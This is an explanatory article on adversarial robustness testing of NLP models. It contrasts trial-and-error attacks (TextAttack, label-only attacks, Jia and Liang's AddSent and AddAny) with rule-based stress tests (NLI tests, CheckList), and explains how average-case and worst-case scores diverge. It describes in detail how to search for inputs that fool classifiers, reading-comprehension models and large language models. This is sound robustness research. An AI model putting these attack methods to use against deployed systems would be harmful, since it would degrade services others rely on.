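# Trial-and-error attacks on NLP models and how they compare with rule-based stress tests

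## How the two kinds of test work and how they are scored

Natural language processing (NLP) models handle human language, for instance to sort reviews, translate documents or answer questions. They can fail on a text after a change that a human reader would barely notice, such as a typo or a synonym. Researchers look for these failures in two main ways. In a trial-and-error attack, or enumeration-based attack, the tester generates many altered versions of a text, runs the model on each and keeps the ones that make it fail. In a rule-based stress test, the tester alters texts by rules written in advance, without looking at the model's answers, and then reports how often the model fails. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) draws a similar distinction between failures that researchers anticipate from their own knowledge and from earlier errors,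 and failures that they find with the help of a model.

Both methods produce percentages that are easy to confuse. A model that gets 98% of altered texts right in a stress test may still fail on most inputs under attack, because testers choose the texts and count the results differently in each method.

### One review, one changed word

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier for film reviews typically has two labels, positive and negative. It computes a confidence score for each label, with the scores adding up to 1, and outputs the label with the higher score.

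*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of that name for running attacks, gives a short example. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. An attack then replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier labelled the review negative with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

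An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail, such as "Spotless performance by the actor". TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* uses the narrower term "adversarial perturbation" when the tester starts from an ordinary input and changes it. The idea came from work on images in 2013, where the altered picture can look identical to the original. Altered text rarely does, except when the attack uses lookalike characters, so NLP researchers aim for similarity instead. Some attacks change a few letters so that the text looks similar, while others swap in synonyms to try to keep its meaning. In both cases, the tester scores the model's output on the altered text against the original answer, assuming that answer is still correct, though human raters do not always agree that it is.

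### The trial-and-error loop

Morris and colleagues break an attack into four parts.

- The goal function decides whether a candidate text counts as a success. For the film review, success means any answer other than "positive".
- The transformation produces candidates. Given "perfect", it might return the ten nearest words in a table of word meanings.
- The constraints throw out unacceptable candidates. Typical ones require a substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, limit the share of words that may change, or set a minimum for the similarity that a second model computes between the two sentences.
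- The search method decides which of the remaining candidates to run next, and what to do with the result.

In each round, the transformation generates candidates, the constraints filter them, the tester queries the model on those that remain, and the search method keeps the most promising one as the starting point for the next round. The loop stops when the goal function reports a success or there is nothing left to try.

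To call a candidate "promising", the search needs a number. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, used

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where x′ is the candidate and F_y(x′) is the model's confidence in the correct label y. The original review scores 0.01, since the classifier was 99% confident in "positive", and the "spotless" version scores close to 1. A candidate that moves the score from 0.01 to 0.30 has not changed the answer, but it marks a direction worth following.

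One common search method first finds which words matter most by deleting each in turn and recording how much the score rises. Deleting "perfect" probably raises the score most, because the remaining text, "performance by the actor", contains no praise. The search therefore starts with "perfect", tries each permitted substitute, keeps the one with the highest score, and moves to the next word only if the model's answer hasn't changed.

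Attacks are harder to compare because their parts are interchangeable. Yoo and colleagues define the search space as the set of all texts that the transformation can produce and that satisfy every constraint. Loosening a constraint enlarges this space, so even an unchanged search method will tend to succeed more often. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate may come from a better search method, a better transformation or looser constraints.

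### The stress test: transformation without search

A rule-based stress test alters texts as an attack does, but without searching for a change that fools the model. Someone writes the rules, a program applies them to every text in a test set, and the model processes each altered text once. If a rule swaps two neighbouring letters, the review might become "Prefect performance by the actor", and every model under test receives that same version.

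*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by gradual denoising, runs a rule-based stress test with nine fixed perturbations. Five change characters, through edits such as deletions, neighbouring-key typos and lookalike letters, each at four noise rates from 5% to 30%. The other four change words, through edits such as synonym substitution and local shuffling, each at three rates. That makes 5 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 32 conditions per benchmark. The score for a noise rate r is the relative loss of accuracy, (A_clean − A_r) / A_clean, so a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.25. The number of queries is known in advance, regardless of how the model performs. A benchmark of 1,000 questions needs 32,000 queries for the altered texts and 1,000 for the clean ones.

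The transformation can be a separate piece of software. *perturber* (2026) is a catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families that doesn't run models or compute scores. It is meant to let research groups apply perturbations identically, since small differences between their own versions make results hard to compare.

The two kinds of test overlap. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists a search method called "all at once", which changes every eligible word in a single step. If such a method never queries the model, it is effectively a stress test. Stress-test rules can also be used in attacks. TextAttack includes an attack that adds a search method to the rules of CheckList, a 2020 toolkit for hand-written tests.

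### What the tester can observe

How well an attack can guide its search depends on what information it gets from the model. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels of access: none, the final label, the confidence scores, and the gradients.

A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each number in the internal representation of the text moved slightly. The tester can use it to rank every possible substitution without running the model on each. As Roth and colleagues explain, the estimated effect of a substitution is the dot product of the gradient with the change that the substitution makes to the input representation. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for all words. The estimate assumes that the error changes almost linearly near the original text and that the other words do not change. Neither assumption is usually true,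 but the search still tends to succeed. Because the estimate can be wrong, some attacks use the gradient to make a shortlist and then run the model on each entry. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient-guided word changes disrupted GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, more than random substitutions at the same rate. The tester must have the model's parameters to compute the gradient, and the makers of most commercial models do not release them.

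Using confidence scores requires less access to the model than using gradients, because the tester only needs to run the model and read the scores, as in the search on the film review. Of the 15 attacks that Zeng and colleagues collected, seven rely on scores alone and an eighth can use either scores or gradients.

Many services return only an answer. *PivotAttack* (2026) calls this label-only setting the most challenging one, because the attacker cannot tell a candidate that almost changes the answer from one that has no effect. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that it is also the realistic setting, since most public interfaces give no confidence scores, every query costs money, and sending many near-identical inputs may expose the attacker. Their attack reverses the usual procedure. It first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then improves the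 clumsy result by proposing one synonym at a time and favouring candidates that stay close to the original. It also counts how often a change at each position has coincided with a changed label, and uses these counts in place of the missing scores. Guo and colleagues ran the attack on models from BERT to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

With no access to the model, the tester writes the altered texts blind. The texts of a rule-based stress test are written this way, and the model's answers are used only for scoring. A blind attack can still succeed often. In the 2020 comparison by Zeng and colleagues, which tested BERT on short film reviews, a blind paraphrasing attack succeeded on 68% of inputs with an average of 11 queries. TextFooler, the score-guided attack that produced the "spotless" review, succeeded on 90% with about 130 queries. But the paraphrases were much less similar to the originals, with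 an average similarity of 0.56 against 0.87 for TextFooler, so part of the 68% may reflect texts whose meaning had changed. More access does not guarantee more success, since one of the gradient-based attacks succeeded on only 16% of inputs.

### Two ways to count failures

Suppose a test has N original texts, and the tester runs the model on n altered versions of each. Let c(i, j) equal 1 if the model answers version j of text i correctly and 0 if it does not. The average-case score is

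average-case score = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/n) Σⱼ c(i, j) ].

It gives the share of altered texts that the model gets right, averaged over the originals. The worst-case score replaces the inner average with a minimum:

worst-case score = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j).

The minimum is 1 only if the model answers every version correctly, so a single failure makes it 0. If the tester tries ten versions of the film review and only the one with "spotless" changes the model's answer, the review contributes 0.9 to the average-case score and 0 to the worst-case score.

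A stress test with several versions of each text can measure either how often the model fails on altered texts or the share of original texts with at least one version that makes it fail. An attack can measure only the second. Because it searches for failures and usually stops when it finds one, the share of its candidates that fail doesn't measure how often the model would fail on altered texts in general.

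Attack papers usually report the result as an attack success rate, and the denominator matters. TextAttack's explanatory page works through a run on 200 film reviews, in which a letter-changing attack targeted an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The model got 43 reviews wrong before any change, which left 157 to attack, for an initial accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of the 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The remaining 29 reviews, which the model had classified correctly and on which the attack failed, give an "accuracy under attack" of 29/200, or 14.5%. That last figure is the worst-case score, provided that the unaltered text counts as one of the versions. The three numbers obey a simple rule:

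accuracy under attack = initial accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A successful attack needed 32.7 queries on average, for reviews of about 19 words.

A worst-case score depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for damaging attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as 1 minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks. An actual test tries only some of those attacks and may miss the most damaging one, so its score is an upper limit on the model's robustness. A better search can lower the score but never raise it. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) recommends reporting average-case and worst-case performance together. It also encourages worst-case testing even where nobody expects an adversary, because such testing may expose weaknesses that random changes miss.

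### Why the two scores move apart

Take a model that fails on any altered text with probability p, and suppose that each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it answers all n versions of a text correctly is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one version makes it fail is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.02, the average-case score stays at 98% however many versions the tester tries. The worst-case score collapses.

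| Versions tried per text (n) | Expected average-case score | Chance of at least one failure | Expected worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% | 18% | 82% |
| 35 | 98% | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 98% | 87% | 13% |
| 200 | 98% | 98% | 2% |

The model is the same in every row, so an attack success rate of 87% can describe a model that fails on one altered text in fifty. A reader who does not know n cannot tell that model from one that fails on almost all of them.

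Real failures are not independent, because some texts are more fragile than others. Suppose that half the reviews never fail and the other half fail on 4% of their versions. The average-case score is still 98%, but after 100 versions the worst-case score is about 51%, not the 13% that the formula gives. In the extreme case, 2% of reviews fail on every version and the rest never fail, and both scores stay at 98% for any n. For random tries, the formula with a single average p therefore exaggerates the gap between the two scores. A guided search tends to widen the gap, because it uses the result of each query and can reach a failure in far fewer tries than random sampling.

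Language models show a gap of this kind. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a small benchmark and had GPT-4 judge the responses against those of a reference model. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.18% over the eleven wordings, but only 9.38% on the worst wording of each query. The worst wording also varied by model, and almost none was the worst for all seven models tested. A fixed list of rules will therefore miss many of a given model's weak points, which is the best argument for running a search. The models are now old, but newer ones still show the gap.

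*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 544 simple prompts, grouped in families of four close variants, and ran each prompt six times. If c of the six runs are correct, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five correct runs out of six give 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% when all 16 answers had to be right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points lower on the first measure and 29.4 points lower on the second.

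If Astra's sixteen tries were independent, each with a 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score was higher, so its failures cluster, mainly within a prompt. Four independent runs of a prompt would all be right about 91% of the time, but the measured figure was 97.5%, so when Astra gets a prompt right once, it almost always gets it right again. Results across the variants in a family are much closer to independent. For the twelve best models, the all-correct score was only 1.9 to 7.8 points above what independent prompts would give. Trying a new wording therefore reveals much more than repeating an old one. These variants are only loosely comparable to perturbation tests, because they may have different correct answers and more than half of the prompts include an image. Kelly and colleagues also kept only variants that at least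 one model in a trial panel had failed, which is a light form of trial and error.

### How many texts there are to try

Consider an attack that may replace any word with a synonym. Each of the W words in a text can stay as it is or give way to one of T substitutes, which makes T + 1 options per word. Multiply the options over all the words, subtract the unaltered text, and the number of possible perturbations is

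(T + 1)^W − 1.

Yoo and colleagues use this formula to explain why attacks need clever search methods. For a 20-word review with ten substitutes for each word, it gives 11^20 − 1 candidates, or about 6.7 × 10^20. Testing them all at a million queries a second would take about 21 million years. Constraints remove many candidates, but seldom enough to make testing the rest practical.

The word-by-word search needs at most 220 queries for the same review, not counting the first run on the original: 20 to rank the words and 200 to try every substitute once. A greedy search that reconsiders all the remaining words after each change needs at most 10 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2,100. Some methods use far more. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, one search that evolves a population of candidates averaged 62,346 queries per text on Yelp reviews. That many queries would still cover only about one in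 10^16 of the possible versions of a 20-word review.

"Enumeration" is a loose name for these attacks, because enumerating means trying everything, and most attacks try only a tiny part of the search space, in an order set by the search method. If such an attack fails, the search found nothing within its budget, but a text that makes the model fail may still exist.

An attack can test every candidate when the text is short or the rules allow few changes. Standard TextAttack attacks don't change common function words, so only three words can change in "Perfect performance by the actor". With ten substitutes for each, there are 11^3 − 1 = 1,330 candidates, few enough to test them all. Some attacks restrict their transformations to make this possible. When an attack tests every candidate, the worst-case score is an exhaustive accuracy, which a better search of the same space cannot lower.

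## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension: one attack with and without search

A reading comprehension model receives a passage and a question, and must find the answer in the passage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked such models by adding one misleading sentence to the passage. They ran two versions of the attack, using the same rules to write the sentence. One version tries several sentences on the model and keeps the most damaging, while the other picks a sentence without looking at the model's answers. The difference between the model's scores under the two versions shows how much more damage the attack does when it can query the model.

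The passages came from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which holds 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a string of words in the paragraph. Researchers usually score answers by F1, which gives partial credit. If P is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model found, then

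F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that answers "Elway" when the correct answer is "John Elway" has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. In 2017 the best model averaged 84.7 on SQuAD and people averaged 91.2.

### Adding a sentence instead of changing a word

Jia and Liang thought rewording the text, as synonym attacks do, was too risky because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Instead, they left the paragraph unchanged and added a sentence about something else at the end. The correct answer stays the same as long as the new sentence doesn't contradict it.

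In one example, the paragraph includes the fact that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a neural network for reading comprehension, answered correctly. Then the attack added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

BiDAF treated a sentence about a different player and a different game as if it answered the question, an error known as overstability. The film review classifier made the opposite error, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity, when it changed its answer although the meaning had hardly changed.

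### AddSent and AddOneSent

The main attack, AddSent, builds its sentence in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a table of word meanings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word can change, the attack gives up and returns the original text.
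2. **Invent a fake answer.** Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one fake answer for each by hand. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the program did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 hand-written grammar rules convert questions into sentences. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
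4. **Have people correct it.** Five crowdworkers edit the sentence independently, since the rules often produce bad grammar. Three others then remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer. Between zero and five versions survive.

AddSent then queries the model with each surviving version and keeps the one that gives the lowest F1. This takes at most five queries and requires the model's answers but not its confidence scores. The second attack, AddOneSent, follows the same four steps but picks a surviving version at random, without querying the model.

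AddOneSent is in effect a rule-based stress test with some human editing, much like later tests that attach distracting phrases to natural language inference problems. AddSent is a very small trial-and-error attack. AddOneSent's expected score is the average-case score over the approved sentences, and AddSent's score is the worst-case score. Both use F1 instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

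### AddAny: a search over strings of words

AddAny searches for any string of ten words that makes the model fail, without using crowdworkers or requiring the string to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and visits the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, then keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The search stops when the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. If that hasn't happened after three passes over the string, AddAny adds four more random strings and searches for another three passes.

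For a question of ten different words, each position has 30 candidates, so a pass takes 300 queries. The first three passes take 900 queries, and a full search with all five strings takes about 5,400. There are at least 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible strings. The strings the search finds are gibberish, full of words from the question. A variant called AddCommon runs the same search with common words only.

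### What the queries add

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The average F1 was 75.4 on the original paragraphs and 36.4 under AddSent. The sixteen AddOneSent scores average 46.6. The rules alone account for about 29 of the 39 points lost under AddSent, or three quarters. Querying the model to choose among at most five sentences accounts for the other 10, and this part was between 7 and 13 points for every model.

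Even AddOneSent was developed with some knowledge of the models it attacked. Jia and Liang developed their methods on four models, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, and ran the other twelve only afterwards. AddOneSent lowered the average score from about 75 in both groups to 43 for the four development models and 48 for the other twelve. The gap may only reflect differences between the models, but people who write rules while watching a model fail are also searching, slowly and by hand.

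Jia and Liang ran AddAny only on the four development models, partly because some of the others did not give the probabilities it needs. They also tested whether examples chosen to fool one model would fool another. The table gives averages over the four models. Where examples were tested on a model other than the one they targeted, the averages are over all twelve pairs of targeted and tested models.

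| Added text | Queries used to choose it | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent, chosen against another model | Up to 5, on the other model | 36.1 |
| AddSent, chosen against the tested model | Up to 5 | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Up to thousands | 46.1 |
| AddAny, chosen against another model | Up to thousands, on the other model | 51.0 |
| AddAny, chosen against the tested model | Up to thousands | 6.7 |

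AddSent lowers these four models' scores by about 12 points more than AddOneSent does. About 7 of those 12 points remain when the tester chooses the sentences by querying a different model. So more than half of the benefit of querying comes from finding sentences that distract models in general, and the rest comes from weaknesses of the particular model.

AddAny is much more specific to its target. Strings that bring their target model down to 6.7 leave other models at 51.0 on average, and a random AddOneSent sentence does more damage than that without any queries. The exceptions were mostly pairs of related models. For example, strings found against the BiDAF ensemble, which combines several trained copies, brought the single BiDAF model down to 25.0.

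Thousands of queries also help little when the candidate words are poor. AddCommon, which searches only common words, did slightly less damage than AddOneSent. Letting the same search also use the question's words lowered the average from 46.1 to 6.7. The range of words the transformation could produce mattered at least as much here as the length of the search.

The models' errors fit this explanation. In 96.6% of the failures under AddSent, the model took its answer from the added sentence. Models also answered correctly under attack more often when the question was short. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Changing one word alters a larger share of a short question than of a long one, so the added sentence may have almost no words in common with the short question.

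### How people did on the same texts

Jia and Liang gave the same paragraphs and questions to crowdworkers, three for each version, and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original texts, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent.

The gap between the last two scores is 9.7 points, almost as large as the models' average gap of 10.2, but it has a different cause. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions, and if five groups of people answer any question, there is a fair chance that one group will make a careless mistake. Only 27.3% of the errors that people made on AddSent after getting the original right came from the added sentence. BiDAF always gives the same answer for the same text, so random mistakes cannot explain its gap. A gap between average-case and worst-case scores is therefore weak evidence of a specific weakness until someone has looked at the errors.

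Jia and Liang checked whether the added sentences could count as answers to the questions. Among 100 cases in which AddSent had fooled the BiDAF ensemble, they found one where the sentence could, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They found none among 100 AddAny strings. They did not test AddAny on crowdworkers because its search needs too many queries to run on people.

### Retraining, and the small change that defeated it

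The obvious defence is to train a model on texts like those that fooled it. Correcting sentences for the whole training set would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang used the uncorrected output of the first three steps. They trained one BiDAF model on the original data plus these altered paragraphs and another on the original data alone.

AddSentMod is a modified version of AddSent that uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person, and puts the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end.

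| Test | F1 after training on original data | F1 after training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model nearly closed the gap on AddSent, but almost all of the gain disappeared on AddSentMod, which puts the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Because AddSentMod makes both changes at once, the result doesn't show which shortcut mattered more.

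Once a model has trained on the output of any fixed set of rules, a high score on tests built with those rules may only show that it recognises them. Here the tester exposed the problem without search, by using a different list of names and putting the distracting sentence in a different position.

### AddSent on later models

Later models do much better on AddSent, but ordinary training on SQuAD still leaves them vulnerable. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, after training it on SQuAD. Its F1 was 89.9 on the original paragraphs and 71.1 on AddSent, where the best of the sixteen models tested in 2017 scored 46.6. On AddAny, the most damaging attack in 2017, RoBERTa-base scored 84.4. AddAny now did far less damage than AddSent, probably because the test used a fixed set of strings found by searching against older models.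 A new search against RoBERTa could give a much lower score.

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) repeated the retraining experiment with ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter model. Scored by exact match, which gives no partial credit, the model got 85.5% of the original questions right and 68.9% of the AddSent ones. After training on a mix with 20% AddSent examples, it got 90.0% and 88.4%. Adding a training objective that taught it to tell the correct name or date from others of the same type raised the AddSent score to 89.9%.

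These results do not show that the problem is solved, because Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test the model on a changed rule like AddSentMod. The model may have learned the same kind of shortcut as BiDAF. The training and test data may also overlap, since Jia and Liang built their AddSent examples from SQuAD's development set, which also supplies the unaltered test questions here. Some of the improvement may therefore come from questions that were already in the training data.

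### Distraction tests of large language models

Tests of large language models use newer kinds of distraction, including text written by a language model instead of by AddSent's grammar rules and crowdworkers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses a fixed prompt to generate a long, plausible document meant to make a problem harder without changing its answer.

The closest modern parallel to the comparison between AddOneSent and AddSent comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, who added distracting context to multiple-choice questions. In the version without search, a single prompt asks a language model to write the distraction. In the version with search, a language model writes one distraction for each wrong option, meant to draw the tested model towards that option. The program discards a candidate if an automatic check finds that the question's meaning has changed,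 or if the text has grown too long. It runs the tested model several times on each remaining candidate and records r, the share of correct answers. Each candidate then gets the value

V = exp(2/r) / depth,

where depth is the number of rounds of additions so far. At equal depth, a candidate that the model answers correctly half the time has a value of about 55, against 7 for one that it always answers correctly. The search adds more text to the candidate with the highest value. It saves a candidate as a success only when r is 0, which gives some protection against counting random slips.

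Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 84.3% on the original questions. They averaged 77.4% with distracting sentences produced without search and 32.3% with those produced with search. The sentences produced without search account for only 13% of the total drop in score, whereas the rules accounted for about three quarters in 2017.

The two ratios are not strictly comparable. AddSent chose among at most five finished sentences, while this search can build up a distraction over many rounds. The search also saves only questions that the targeted model failed in every run, so the 32.3% seems to describe a set selected for failure and probably exaggerates the effect on questions in general. The direction of the difference is still plausible. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, argues that fixed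 distractions have limited effect on current models. The search also cost less than one US cent for each question it turned into a failure.

Well-made fixed distractors can still lower a model's score. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that adding four misleading paragraphs to questions that require several facts lowered GPT-4's score by 14 F1 points. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) hid one true fact among ordinary sentences and decoys in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. At a fixed text length, decoys in the same format as the true fact reduced accuracy most, which is the principle behind AddSent.

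Ghaffari and colleagues also derived a limit on accuracy when N decoys compete with the true fact in one text. In simplified form it is

accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × q^N,

where a is the accuracy that the model could reach without using the fact, and q is the chance that a single decoy is too weak to draw attention away from it. With a = 0 this is the same curve as (1 − p)^n for n separate versions of a text, and it rests on a similar assumption, that the decoys' strengths are independent.

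Real edits lower scores less than any of these attacks. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answer. Sixteen BERT-type models lost at most about 3% of their F1. They then collected the cases where at least one of these models had failed, and found that much larger language models often failed on them too, just as failures on AddSent carried over from one model to others.

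Gibberish, however, still affects each model differently. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of random made-up words before exam questions, with no search. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. But on the tenth of the questions where the gibberish did most harm, its accuracy fell by 26.2 points after a correction for chance. Gains on other questions hid much of this loss in the average. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 10.0 points on its worst tenth and barely changed on average.

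The questions on which gibberish misled a model differed from model to model, and the average correlation between the models' changes was 0.00. Knowing these questions for one model therefore helps little in predicting them for another.

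## NLI stress tests and CheckList: finding failures with hand-written rules

Jia and Liang tested one kind of distraction on one task. A year later, *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) introduced six rules for a different task, natural language inference, with each rule aimed at a different weakness. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits Naik, Ravichander and colleagues with introducing the term "stress test" to this field.

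In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. Random guessing is right about 33% of the time. Most of the stress tests alter sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs from many kinds of writing.

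### From one model's errors to six rules

Naik and colleagues began with pairs that the strongest MultiNLI model of the time had got wrong, and sorted them by apparent cause. The model, by Nie and Bansal, was a stack of BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions. It tended to answer "entailment" when the two sentences shared many words, and "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a word such as "not". Some causes, such as missing knowledge about the world, are hard to reproduce with a program. Others led to these six tests:

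- **Antonyms.** A program replaces a word with its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" is paired with "I hate the Cinderella story". The correct answer is always contradiction.
- **Numerical reasoning.** The pairs come from algebra problems. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, it follows that he has less than 750 pounds.
- **Word overlap.** The program adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. This changes nothing about its meaning but lowers the share of words that the two sentences have in common.
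- **Negation.** The program adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which brings in a "not" that has no bearing on the answer.
- **Length mismatch.** The program adds "and true is true" to the premise five times, making it much longer than the hypothesis.
- **Spelling errors.** The program puts a typo in one word, so that "orders" becomes "ordets".

The antonym and numerical tests check whether a model has a particular skill. The other four check whether it gives the same answer when the text contains irrelevant or misspelt words.

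Naik and colleagues ran six models on the tests. The table compares the Nie and Bansal model with a plain BiLSTM baseline, using text from the same genres as the training data where possible.

| Test | Nie and Bansal model, accuracy | Plain BiLSTM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 74% | 70% |
| Antonyms | 15% | 13% |
| Numerical reasoning | 21% | 31% |
| Word overlap | 47% | 57% |
| Negation | 40% | 51% |
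| Length mismatch | 48% | 50% |
| Spelling errors | 51% | 65% |

Both models did far worse than chance on antonyms. If they had only lacked the words' meanings, they would have done better, so they had probably learned to label near-identical sentences as entailment. A high score on this test would be weak evidence that a model understands antonyms, because a program that always answers "contradiction" would get 100%.

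The Nie and Bansal model did better than the baseline on ordinary text but worse on five of the six tests. This may be partly because the rules came from that model's own errors. The same problem may affect the four models Jia and Liang used to develop AddOneSent.

### Missing training data or a weak model

A low score on a stress test can mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that its training data never included anything like the test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They took a model trained on ordinary data, trained it further on a small number of stress-test examples (a step called fine-tuning), and tested it again on both kinds of data.

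Let A be the model's accuracy on ordinary text before fine-tuning, and let C₀ and C₁ be its accuracy on the stress test before and after. The share of the gap that fine-tuning closes is

(C₁ − C₀) / (A − C₀).

If a model scores 75% on ordinary text and goes from 50% to 73% on the stress test, it has closed 23/25 of the gap, or 92%. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

1. The gap closes and accuracy on ordinary text holds up. The original training data probably lacked variety.
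2. Neither score changes much. The model seems unable to adapt, which points to a weakness in the model itself.
3. Accuracy on ordinary text falls, whatever happens on the stress test. The two datasets probably differ in some systematic way, for example because one contains a shortcut that the other does not.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of the six NLI tests, using two neural networks, ESIM and the decomposable attention model. The word overlap and negation tests showed the first outcome. ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on each with 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set.

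The result for negation fits what researchers know about the training data. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) cites earlier analyses which found that common NLI datasets contain few negations and that removing them often leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model can therefore fit most of this data without learning when "not" matters.

Spelling errors and length mismatch gave the second outcome. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that processes individual letters, and it did not adapt to the spelling errors. The problem therefore wasn't just that the model treats misspelt words as unknown words. The evidence from length mismatch is weaker because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on that test to begin with.

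The numerical reasoning test gave the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples but became much worse on ordinary text. Three rules that only check where the phrases "more than" and "less than" occur correctly answer 82% of the pairs, so a model could do well on this test without comparing any numbers or learning arithmetic, which nobody would expect from so few examples. Liu and colleagues, who found these rules, left out the antonym test because fine-tuning on it would only teach a model to answer "contradiction".

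The same method gave the third outcome on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap but lost accuracy on the original questions, probably because it had again learned to ignore the last sentence.

Even the first outcome doesn't prove that a weakness is gone. Naik and colleagues found that retraining a model on one tautology did not protect it from a different one. Similarly, retraining BiDAF on AddSent gave it little protection against AddSentMod.

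Later researchers also used inoculation to improve models, as *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) did for question answering. But inoculation can have serious side effects. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) took models that check statements against tables and fine-tuned them on 100 to 300 altered examples. The models improved on the harder altered examples but got worse on the original test sets.

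### CheckList: a grid of skills and tests

Naik and colleagues based their tests on the errors of one model on one task. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, is a method and software tool for writing such tests for almost any language task. Its approach comes from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking at its code.

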